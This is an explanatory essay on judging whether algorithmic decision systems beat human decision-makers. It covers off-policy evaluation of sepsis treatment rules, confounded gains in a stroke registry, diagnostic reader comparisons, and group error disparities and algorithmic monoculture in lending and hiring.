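Suppose doctors make one decision on Monday and one on Tuesday, and the rule gives a high dose to anyone with low blood pressure. On Tuesday, 100 patients have low pressure. Doctors give 40 of them a high dose, and 10 of these die, a death rate of 25%. They give the other 60 a low dose, and 24 die, a rate of 40%. The model assigns all 100 patients a risk of 25%, because the rule would have given all of them the high dose. The next step is to average the Tuesday risks of the patients who received the rule's dose on Monday. If half of them had low pressure on Tuesday and the other half had recovered and faced a 5% risk, the rule's estimated death rate is 15%.

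No patient has to match the rule on both days, so this method uses far more of the records, but it depends on the model being right. If the 40 patients who got the high dose were stronger in ways that nobody recorded, 25% is too optimistic for the other 60. If doctors never gave a high dose to patients like these, the model has to extrapolate.

Some developers skip the separate model and report the values that the algorithm calculated while choosing treatments. These values tend to be too optimistic. If five treatments all carry a 20% risk of death, some will look safer than others in the records by chance. The algorithm will pick the one that looks safest, with an apparent risk of perhaps 15%, and the developer will report that figure as the rule's expected result.

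### What the AI Clinician's developers reported

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their rule. They evaluated each by reweighting the Boston admissions they had set aside, and picked the version with the best lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals. The doctors' treatment had a value of 56.9 and the rule's had 84.5, so they concluded that the rule's choices were reliably better on average. The rule tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in these hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with 30% under the rule.

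If we ignore the small discount, a value of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients would die. Including the discount lowers that figure. In the hospitals' records, 16.4% of patients died before discharge. Taken literally, the estimate implies that different doses of two treatments would prevent at least half of the deaths.

The researchers also compared the doses patients received with the doses the rule recommended. Death rates were lowest when the two matched and rose as the actual doses moved further above or below the recommended doses. The researchers said the rule still needed testing in clinical trials with real-time data.

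### Why never treating patients looked like a good policy

Earlier in 2018, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues showed how fragile such results are in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician were among the coauthors. The team trained a very similar rule, with 750 states and 25 treatments, on sepsis patients from the same Boston database and evaluated it on 3,855 patients not used in training.

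On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had a weight above zero. Their records were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for the whole group. Even for a rule that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 patients received treatment that matched it throughout.

With one of the reweighting methods, never giving fluids or vasopressors looked like the best policy. The only patients who match that policy are those whose doctors saw no need for either treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. The weights should correct for this, but they can't when doctors treat nearly all of the sickest patients. Lenders have the same problem with applicants whom their officers always refuse.

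Fitting a model did not solve the problem. In this study, which used a steeper discount, the doctors' policy had a value of about 30, while the model's estimate for the learned rule was about 70. Gottesman and colleagues calculated that a value of 50 would mean no patient died, so 70 would require no deaths and much shorter stays. Methods that combine a model with reweighting gave steadier results but still had some of this upward bias.

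They also tested the U-shaped curve by drawing it for a rule that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Both curves had the same shape as the learned rule's, and for vasopressors the three were indistinguishable. This happens because most doses are tiny compared with the largest ones, so the gap between the actual and the recommended dose is nearly the same as the actual dose. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. The curve reflects this pattern whatever the rule recommends, so it is not evidence for the AI Clinician.

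Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found a similar warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. About two thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, so a policy of withholding the drug matched their treatment, and their survival raised its score.

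Jeter and colleagues think the method also hides the rule's hardest cases. Suppose doctors treat a very sick patient aggressively and the patient dies. That death counts against the doctors, but if the rule would have withheld treatment, the case doesn't match the rule and gets almost no weight in its score. A rule can therefore score better by differing from the doctors on the patients who are most likely to die.

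They also tried to reproduce the work with 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, 40% of whom died. The best version of their rule seemed to reduce deaths to about 30%, but for one patient it recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below the recommended minimum. The replication was inexact because they used sicker patients and one-hour steps, and the developers released their code only days before the critique appeared. One patient's chart also can't show how often the rule fails this way. The result for the no-drug policy is the more serious objection because it concerns the original evaluation.

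Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, later found the same tendency to withhold treatment. They traced it to states that group together patients who differ in important ways. If a state includes some patients in shock and some who are not, those not in shock get less treatment and survive more often, so the algorithm associates less treatment with survival. Liu and colleagues defined the states to separate these patients better. Within a state, doctors' vasopressor doses then differed less between patients in shock and other patients. But a policy of almost no treatment still had about the same estimated value as the doctors' treatment.

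### Measurements from after the decision

Grouping the records into four-hour steps creates another problem. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at 1 p.m., a doctor starts a vasopressor at 2 p.m. and the pressure recovers by 3 p.m. A developer might use the average measurements from noon to 4 p.m. as the state, and the dose from the same four hours as the action. The state then includes the recovery that the drug caused. A rule trained this way chooses the 2 p.m. dose using measurements from 3 p.m., which the doctor could not have had at the time.

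*Off by a beat* (Shengpu Tang and colleagues, 2026), cited in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), studies how this slip affects sepsis rules. The slip makes the comparison with doctors unfair and can also lead to rules that recommend bad treatment. Jeter and colleagues had warned that a four-hour average may show normal blood pressure alongside a vasopressor dose, so a rule derived from these records could recommend the drug for patients whose blood pressure is normal.

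Komorowski and colleagues checked one timing problem. Records list laboratory results at the time staff took the sample, not when the doctor received them. When the researchers shifted the results of slower tests four hours later, the rule's value barely changed. This check did not address blood pressure or heart rate, which can change within minutes of a dose.

The usual fix is to take the state from the previous step, so that the noon-to-4 dose goes with the measurements from 8 a.m. to noon. This keeps the rule from using later measurements, but the 1 p.m. collapse falls in the same step as the drug and looks like a result of it. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, looked for such reversals in the records of real intensive care patients on insulin. In more than 70% of cases where a blood sugar reading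 preceded a change in the insulin dose, grouping the records reversed the apparent order, and the problem grew with the length of the step. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

To see whether this matters for patients, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. An AI system trained in the simulator stood in for a competent doctor and generated records by making decisions at irregular intervals. The researchers trained three algorithms on the original records and on versions regrouped into steps of 10 minutes, two hours and four hours, then had each resulting rule treat the virtual patients.

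Two of the three algorithms did substantially better than the simulated doctor when they learned from the original records. The third only imitates the decisions in the data, so it had little chance of improving on them. With four-hour steps, all three did worse than the simulated doctor, and up to 60% worse than rules trained on the original records.

An evaluation from the records alone would have missed this. On data with two-hour or four-hour steps, fitted Q-evaluation predicted that rules would do 1.5 to 3 times as well as the simulated doctor when they actually did the same or worse. The training and evaluation data had the same distortions, so treatments that looked good in one also looked good in the other. On the original records, the predictions were fairly accurate.

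This is strong evidence that an evaluation from records can fail badly, because the researchers could compare each prediction with what happened. It is weaker evidence about how much harm four-hour steps do in sepsis, because the virtual patients were simpler than real ones and the timing of decisions was random, whereas a real doctor acts faster when a patient gets worse. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on real sepsis records. Rules with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall, but the pattern depended on the training method. Sun and Tang could only score the rules by reweighting the records, so they could not check whether the scores were right.

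### A stroke registry with 129,000 admissions

The AI Clinician was one of three widely cited systems whose developers reported improvements of 10% to 32% over doctors. It and a 2024 system were for sepsis, and the third, from 2025, was for coronary artery disease. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used the same general approach on stroke patients to test whether it could produce a gain that wasn't real.

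The data came from a South Korean registry of 129,033 admissions to 20 large hospitals for ischemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain. Rhee's main analysis used the 44,894 patients with complete records who arrived after national treatment guidelines changed in 2018. During the first phase of treatment and again at discharge, doctors chose among six drug strategies to prevent another stroke, such as two drugs that stop blood cells from clumping, or a blood thinner with a cholesterol-lowering statin.

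Rhee tried five families of algorithms and 14 ways of defining the reward. In a first test, all five families used the same reward, and none clearly beat the doctors. Rhee then took one algorithm and varied the reward, starting with one based on each patient's disability after three months, on a standard scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). With this reward, fitted Q-evaluation gave the learned rule a small advantage over the doctors. When Rhee added a penalty for patients whose condition worsened in the first 72 hours, the advantage grew and became highly significant.

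It also passed a common check for unrecorded factors, the E-value, which measures how strongly such a factor would have to influence both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value was about 18, so only an extremely strong unrecorded factor could have produced the gain. A researcher following standard practice could have published it as an improvement over doctors.

But the reward largely reflected how ill patients were when they arrived. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's later disability from information at admission, and its predictions explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. A patient with a mild stroke might be predicted to end up at 1 on the scale and do so, while a patient with a severe stroke might be predicted to end up at 4 but reach 3. The original reward favors the first patient. Rhee's corrected reward subtracts the prediction, so the first patient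 scores zero and the second gets credit for doing better than expected.

| Reward | Rule's gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability after three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Predicted disability subtracted, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Predicted disability subtracted, original penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
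| Predictions subtracted from both disability and penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| Disability after one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| Same, with predicted disability subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 in these units, and Rhee treats one point as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The gain after full correction is about 1.5% of that difference and could easily be due to chance. Even the strongest three-month result, +0.0101, was only about 6% of it. With tens of thousands of patients, a difference too small for anyone to notice can be highly statistically significant.

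The correction is persuasive because, in principle, it should not change the rule's estimated gain over the doctors. Both treat the same patients, so subtracting a prediction based on admission data changes both scores by the same amount. If the gain disappears, either the original estimate mixed the effect of severity with that of treatment, or the algorithm learned a different rule from the corrected reward. The three-month comparison is harder to interpret because the corrected reward also drops an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. The one-year comparison does not have this problem, and there the gain disappeared entirely.

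Rhee acknowledges that the correction may also have removed up to 27% of a real benefit. Adding that back would raise the three-month gain, calculated without the early-worsening penalty, from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is still under 3% of a meaningful difference. Two analyses that did not use reinforcement learning had similar results. In one, the apparent benefit shrank by 75% to 90% after the same correction. In the other, none of the drug choices compared significantly reduced repeat ischemic strokes.

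Rhee could not use reweighting as the main method, even though each patient had only two decisions, because the effective sample size was about 94 out of 44,894. This was partly because doctors rarely prescribed some of the six strategies. The algorithms' estimates of their own value were also unreliable, since over roughly 450 training runs they were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation.

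The study shows that the approach can produce a convincing gain that disappears under one more check. Rhee did not reanalyze the data behind the earlier gains of 10% to 32%, so the study does not show that those gains were false. None of the three earlier papers reported that check or used fitted Q-evaluation. As a rough illustration, Rhee suggests that the claimed gains might shrink to between 0.1% and 0.3% if the algorithms' own estimates had inflated them as much as in the stroke data. Rhee calls this speculative, and it fits these papers poorly because, according to Rhee's review, two of them used reweighting and the third matched similar patients.

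The stroke setting also left little room for improvement. The specialist hospitals followed the guidelines closely, and more than 80% of patients with an irregular heartbeat already received a blood thinner. Almost nothing in the data changed between the two decisions, so an algorithm designed for long sequences had little to learn from. Rhee, who works for a medical AI company, does not conclude that the approach would fail for other stroke treatments or in hospitals with more varied practice.

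### The case for using the records anyway

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that trained treatment rules on health records. Only three included a prospective trial with human patients, and two used a simulated environment. The other 45 relied entirely on past records. In 43 of the 50, the researchers regrouped the records into regular time steps.

Gottesman and colleagues did much to expose these problems, but they still defend the use of hospital records. Their 2018 paper compares ignoring such data to telling doctors to learn only from their own patients and never from colleagues. They think it would be unethical to waste information that could improve care. They advise less ambitious goals. An algorithm can't discover a treatment that no doctor has tried, but it may be able to identify which of the treatments doctors already use work best for which patients.

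In a later comment, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) suggest questions to ask about any claim that a rule beats doctors. Did the rule have all the information that influenced the doctors? How many patients does the estimate really depend on? Will the rule behave as intended in practice, including at another hospital or a year later? They expect records to be most reliable for refining existing practice.

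A rule can also let doctors choose among several treatments for each state. Gottesman and colleagues point out that such a rule will match more past patients, which makes it easier to evaluate. Liu and colleagues built a version that marks each dose as acceptable, worse than the best option, or too rare in the records to judge. Even this more cautious system rejected about 70% of the decisions that doctors had made. Such a large departure from current practice needs stronger evidence than the records can easily provide.

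Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural timing of decisions and using algorithms that account for it, because their evaluations were fairly accurate when they did so. Rhee expects the approach to be most useful when patients' conditions change between decisions, doctors have used every treatment often enough, and the reward has passed a test like the one in the stroke study. Sepsis meets the first criterion much better than stroke prevention does, but it involves a long series of decisions, so matching patients are scarce.

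In Rhee's stroke results, the estimated effect of treatment was 4.6 times as large in patients with severe strokes as in those with mild ones. Rhee takes this as a reason to analyze patients with severe strokes separately in a randomized trial, not as proof that any drug works better for them.

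## Equal accuracy with different errors

Among 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. One reader of their scans misses 50 of the ill patients and raises no false alarms. Another misses 5 and raises 45 false alarms. Each makes 50 errors, so both are 95% accurate, but their errors would have very different consequences for patients.

Which reader is better depends on the loss weight *w*, the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative. Per 1,000 patients, the first reader's loss is 50 and the second's is 5 + 45*w*.

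| Loss per 1,000 patients | Reader who misses 50 | Reader who raises 45 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.1 (a false alarm means one more scan) | 50 | 9.5 |
| *w* = 2 (a false alarm means risky surgery, and most missed cases are mild) | 50 | 95 |

The two readers tie only when *w* is 1, the weight that accuracy assumes.

### Matching a system to people

Each reader works at a single operating point. A system that gives every patient a risk score has an operating point for each cut-off, so its developer can make it look better or worse by choosing the cut-off. In another invented test, a reader catches 80 of the 100 ill patients and flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones. The table shows how a system performs on the same patients.

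| | Ill patients caught | Healthy patients flagged | Loss at *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 80 | 90 | 29.0 |
| System, very strict cut-off | 70 | 30 | 33.0 |
| System, as many misses as the reader | 80 | 54 | 25.4 |
| System, as many patients flagged as the reader | 86 | 84 | 22.4 |
| System, as many false alarms as the reader | 87 | 90 | 22.0 |
| System, very lenient cut-off | 95 | 270 | 32.0 |

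Matching the number of positive decisions suits an institution with limited capacity, such as a city with a fixed number of jail places. Matching one error rate makes sense if an institution has already decided how much of that error to accept. Both kinds of match normally put the same decision-maker ahead. A system that catches more ill patients with the same number of false alarms can also catch the same number with fewer false alarms. The size of the gain depends on what is held constant, as in the New York bail study. This system either catches 7 more ill patients or raises 36 fewer false alarms.

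The third approach is to state the loss weight and let the system and the reader each operate at any level of strictness. This can change which side wins. At a *w* of 0.1, the system loses to the reader at its strictest and most lenient cut-offs, although it ranks patients better. The system can also beat a person whom it cannot match at that person's own operating point. The reader who caught 50 patients with no false alarms may be more skilled than the system at that level of strictness, but has a loss of 50, while the system's best is 22. Developers should fix the cut-off before the test, because choosing it afterward on the same patients makes the system look better than it is.

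Researchers often match an error rate only approximately. *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs* (2025) compared a system with four readers on 118 dental X-rays. The system's sensitivity to dark areas around the tips of tooth roots, a possible sign of infection, was 67.9 points higher than the average reader's. A statistical test also ruled out a loss of 5 points or more in specificity, the share of problem-free cases it correctly clears. A 5-point margin hardly matters beside such a large gain, but for missing teeth the gain in sensitivity was only 4.7 points, so the same margin allowed a loss in specificity about as large as the gain.

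### The average reader

The dental study's "average human reader" is a common baseline that can mislead. For example, two readers could be exactly as good as the system in the table, with one working at its strictest cut-off and the other at its most lenient. On average they catch 82.5 ill patients and flag 150 healthy ones. At a cut-off in between, the system catches 87 and flags only 90, so it seems better than they are on both counts. This happens because each further step toward leniency catches fewer additional ill patients per false alarm. The operating points at one level of skill therefore lie on a curve, and the average of two points on it falls below it.

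Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, explain that averaging readers' sensitivity and specificity separately consistently understates human performance but not the system's. A review they cite found such averages in at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI. They recommend fitting a curve through the readers' individual sensitivity and specificity points, as researchers already do when they pool studies of a diagnostic test. Researchers can then compare the area under this curve (AUC) with the system's, and its margin of error reflects the number of readers as well as the number of patients.

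They applied this method to several well-known studies.

| Task | System's AUC | Readers' AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) |
| Knee scans | 0.937 | 0.953 (0.937 to 0.969) |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays, 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) |

In the skin cancer study, the "average dermatologist" fell below the system's curve, but only four of the 22 dermatologists did worse than that average. The pneumonia system's developers had reported a statistically significant advantage over radiologists, but the reanalysis, with four readers and about 60 cases of pneumonia, found no convincing difference.

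Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated most of the readers' results by eye from published charts. A fitted curve also extends to levels of strictness at which no reader works, and its AUC depends partly on those levels. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the original comparisons were unfair than that the dermatologists were better.

*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) avoids averaging by comparing a mammography system with one radiologist who graded scans on a fine scale. This gives a full ROC curve for the radiologist, but a single radiologist may be unusually good or bad.

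### Errors by group

A total error count can also hide whom the errors affect. In a hypothetical comparison, staff and a system each make decisions on 1,000 people, half from each of two groups.

| Errors | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| System | 5 | 35 | 40 |

The system makes a fifth fewer errors, and group B suffers 10 more than before.

To find such a pattern, evaluators need both the system's and people's errors for each group, but they rarely have people's. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024) point out in *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* that organizations seldom have a trusted record of what the right decision would have been, so many compare selection rates instead. Under the US "four-fifths rule", for example, a hiring process looks suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. But unequal rates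 can arise without bias, since a fair doctor will treat a larger share of a group where the disease is more common. Equal rates can also hide bias, since a company that must interview a certain share of minority candidates can meet the quota by choosing weak ones.

Dong and colleagues propose estimating a person's error rates for each group with a model trained on that person's past decisions. The model picks up the person's bias, and they correct for any bias that the training adds. They then estimate the error rates using a small set of cases with trusted answers, such as the judgments of senior recruiters with unlimited time. In their tests, the method did as well as the alternatives or better.

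Pooling can hide group differences too. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics, to screen applicants with online games. Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. But US guidelines apply the test to each job, and 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the researchers expect the true totals to be higher. Selection rates alone don't show whether these differences were errors.

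### The fintech loan audit

Because lenders charge for risk, the returns on their loans can also reveal group errors. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same. A group whose loans earn more is paying too much. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019, approving and pricing them without human intervention.

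Default rates would have been a poorer test. A lender that accepts everyone with a default risk below 10% holds all groups to the same standard. But if most applicants in one group have a risk near 9% and most in another near 2%, the first group's borrowers will default more often.

| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender | How a model without race or gender estimates their risk | Change in approvals if the model uses both | Change in average interest rate |
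|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | Too low | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic, Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | About right | +1 point | Little change |
| Men | 8.3% | About right | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | Slightly too high | +1.5 points | Little change |

The lower profits on loans to Black borrowers and men suggest that these groups got favorable prices for their risk. The lender wanted higher returns on riskier loans, and both groups were among the riskier borrowers, so their loans should have been slightly more profitable than average.

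The lender did not share its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same inputs and compared its predictions with what borrowers did. The lender's actual interest rates gave indirect evidence of errors that differed by group. Among people paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected the errors for every group but raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so an evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen almost nothing wrong.

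US law prohibits lenders from using race or gender in these decisions. Congress wrote the rule when loan officers decided case by case, and banning the use of race was a natural way to stop prejudice. With an automated model, the ban prevents the lender from correcting an error that overcharges women. Correcting it would also mean fewer and more expensive loans for Black borrowers. Ignoring race and gender is one idea of fairness, and charging equally risky people the same price is another. This lender could not do both with the information it had.

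Coots and colleagues wrote that the price differences might count as disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice has unjustified unequal effects. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the US consumer finance regulator has since taken the view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Its rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may disagree. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) notes that such claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The rule reduces the pressure on lenders to fix such errors, but they still may not use the most direct fix, which is to set prices by race or gender.

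The audit covers one lender, and the platform had to infer race and gender from names and other data. The profit test also covers prices but not refusals, so a lender that turned away minority applicants at random and treated the rest fairly would pass. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether loan officers would have priced these groups more accurately.

### When prejudice makes a group look better

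Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a system trained on prejudiced decisions can reverse the prejudice, though many people expect such a system to copy it.

Suppose 100 loan applicants from group A and 100 from group B all have identical records. In interviews, loan officers learn unrecorded details that reveal differences in the applicants' risk of default. Each group has 40 people with a 5% risk, 40 with a 15% risk and 20 with a 40% risk. The officers lend to people in group A with a risk of up to 15% but, out of prejudice, accept a risk of only 5% from group B. What a model learns from these decisions depends on what its developers train it to predict.

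| The model predicts | Group A | Group B | Group it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, learned from approved borrowers | 10% | 5% | B |
| Approval by the officers | 80% | 40% | A |
| Default, counting everyone refused as a defaulter | 28% | 62% | A |

If everyone got a loan, 16% of each group would default. A lender that trained a model on approved borrowers and accepted predicted default risks of up to 8% would approve all of group B and nobody in group A. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

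In their model, the officers approve an applicant from group B when

expected chance of repayment, given the records and the interview ≥ *c* + *τ*

where *c* is the standard for group A and *τ* measures the prejudice. In the example, *c* is 85% and *τ* is 10 points. Raising *τ* removes the weakest of the approved applicants from group B, so the average repayment rate of those who remain can only rise or stay the same. This average is what the model learns. Its prediction for group B gets further from the truth as the officers become more prejudiced, but the error helps the group. The logic also works in reverse, so data from officers who deliberately favored a group can lead a model to disfavor it.

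The result depends on several conditions. Outcomes must be recorded only for approved applicants, and the recorded outcomes must be free of bias. The officers must hold one group to a harsher standard and have useful information that is not in the records. The developers must train on the approved cases without correcting for the missing ones. The model's inputs must include each person's group or data that reveals it. Without that information, the effect can go in either direction. The result still holds if the officers make random mistakes, provided that the mistakes meet a technical condition.

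Rambachan and Roth illustrated this with police searches in New York, where records from 2008 to 2013 include over 350,000 searches of people whom officers had stopped. They selectively deleted searches to create datasets with different amounts of bias against Black people. As the bias grew, a model trained only on the remaining searches to predict who was carrying contraband put fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search itself, or that treated everyone unsearched as carrying nothing, put more Black people in that half. Because the researchers created the bias, the exercise confirms how the mechanism works but does not show how large its effect is in real police data.

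Bias reversal doesn't explain the fintech audit. If officers had held Black applicants to a harsher standard, the Black borrowers they approved would have defaulted less often than others with similar records. In the audit, these borrowers defaulted more often, and the lender held no interviews.

### Accuracy and fairness when outcomes are missing

An institution that finds a gap between groups can ask whether another rule would be fairer without being less accurate. Similarly, under US employment law, an employer may have to give up a selection method if a less discriminatory one would serve its purposes as well. Economists describe each rule by its error rate for each of the two groups and the gap between the groups on some measure of fairness, such as the share refused. A rule is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other rule is at least as good on all three numbers and better on one.

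When past decisions leave some outcomes unobserved, nobody can calculate the error rates exactly. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that the records can still be enough to prove that an existing rule is off the frontier. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, and officers gave loans to 60 of them, of whom 55 repaid. An existing automated rule would refuse all 100. The most favorable assumption for this rule is that the 40 applicants without loans would all have defaulted. Even then, it makes 55 errors, while a rule that approves everyone makes 45. If any of the 40 would have repaid, the difference is larger, up to 90 errors.

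A rule fails this kind of test if it can't be on the frontier even when every missing outcome counts in its favor. The paper proves that a single alternative will then lower the error rates of both groups without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. It also gives a formula for the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement. If the rule passes the test, the records can't rule out that it is already on the frontier.

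These results count all errors equally and measure fairness by the share of positive decisions in each group. They also require that, for every kind of applicant, the records include some people who repaid and some who defaulted, which excludes applicants whom officers always refuse. The existing rule must use only recorded facts, so the test can compare one algorithm with another but not with an officer who interviews applicants. The October 2026 draft is theoretical, and applications to real data are still to come, so it is unclear how often rules in use would fail the test.

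### Whether a system should do no worse for every group

A policymaker who cares about the gap may choose a rule on the frontier that is less accurate for both groups than some alternative. This choice is open to what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. As *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains, someone who cares only about equality would rather have everybody equally badly off than have some people better off than others.

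Several proposals replace strict equality with some kind of floor. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) discusses guaranteeing every group a minimum selection rate or accuracy, or choosing the rule that is best for the worst-off group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a separate baseline for each group to rule out levelling down. When a system would replace human decision-makers, an obvious baseline is how each group fares under their decisions, with the requirement that no group do worse under the system.

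In the example of the two groups, this requirement would block the system, because group B's errors would rise from 25 to 35. Supporters of the requirement can argue that people in group B should not face more errors for the sake of gains that go entirely to group A. The requirement also encourages institutions to look for a better arrangement. If the system decided for group A and the staff for group B, there would be 30 errors in total, fewer than if either decided for both groups, and neither group would be worse off.

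But that solution treats people differently because of their group, which lending law forbids when the groups are defined by race or gender. The requirement can also protect an advantage that a group got by mistake. Correcting the fintech lender's model would raise prices for Black borrowers and men, so a rule that no group may pay more would leave women overcharged. The more groups an evaluator checks, the more likely one is to look worse by chance. If a system were exactly as good as the staff for 20 separate groups, tests with a 5% error rate would wrongly show harm to at least one group about 64% of the time. An evaluator could also easily miss real harm to a small group.

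These objections are stronger against an automatic veto than against the baseline itself. An institution that finds a group worse off by more than chance would explain should have to give a reason for going ahead and look for a remedy first. The reason should be stronger if the group already suffers more errors or has no alternative to the institution.

### Rare and severe errors

Error counts usually weight all errors of the same type equally. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two people who are wrongly refused loans of similar size, one for education and the other for a vacation home. Each refusal counts as one error, although being refused the education loan may change the course of that person's life.

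Similar accuracy can hide serious danger. Suppose that in a year a radiologist misses 50 broken bones, all of them minor, while a system misses 45 minor fractures and 3 broken necks. The system makes fewer errors, but it is worse if missing a broken neck is more than 1.7 times as bad as missing a minor fracture, as surely everyone would agree. Evaluators can weight each kind of error separately, but they first have to observe the rare ones. If a system makes no severe errors in 300 cases, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1%. To compare severe errors, evaluators may need to collect dangerous cases deliberately.

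### Repeated errors and shared models

People and machines also differ in how their errors repeat. A tired loan officer may refuse someone on Friday whom they would have approved on Monday. That is unfair, but the applicant can try again. A model that misjudges an applicant will usually do so every time it sees the same data. But its developer can find the mistake by rerunning old cases and then correct it everywhere at once.

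The difference grows when several institutions use the same model. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, about one person is refused by all three, but if the lenders share a model, 100 people are. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because fewer people who would default get loans. If each lender wrongly approves 10% of such applicants, 271 in every 1,000 will get a loan from at least one of three independent lenders, but only 100 will if the lenders share a model.

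Critics use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a market in which many institutions rely on the same or similar algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues looked for its effects in their hiring data. The vendor kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, with a model for each position. On average, the models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications. By a rough calculation from that average, about 3% of people with four applications would be rejected every time if the decisions were unrelated, but the observed figure was 10%. The researchers' own benchmark, which used each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed share of people rejected every time.

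They then ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But most people apply for only a few, related jobs. When the simulation limited applicants to jobs related to those they had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been unrelated.

For contrast, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The number of applicants whom every employer ignored was about what unrelated decisions would produce. This is a weak human baseline because the experimenters designed the applications to be equally attractive, so there were no poor candidates for all the firms to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and independent human recruiters would also agree about many of them.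 The hiring data therefore show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

Language models may bring similar problems to résumé screening. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, only about 6% of applicants would get no interview from any of ten firms. When all the firms used models from one company, or all used the latest models, somewhat more applicants got no interviews than when each firm picked a model at random. The simulation also did not measure whether the excluded applicants suited the job.

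Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The runner-up at one firm may be the next firm's first choice, since the winner is no longer available. A shared algorithm can also make discrimination easier to detect, because one ranking determines every result. Their argument assumes a fixed number of jobs, so it is weaker for credit, where lenders that judge applicants differently may lend to more people in total.

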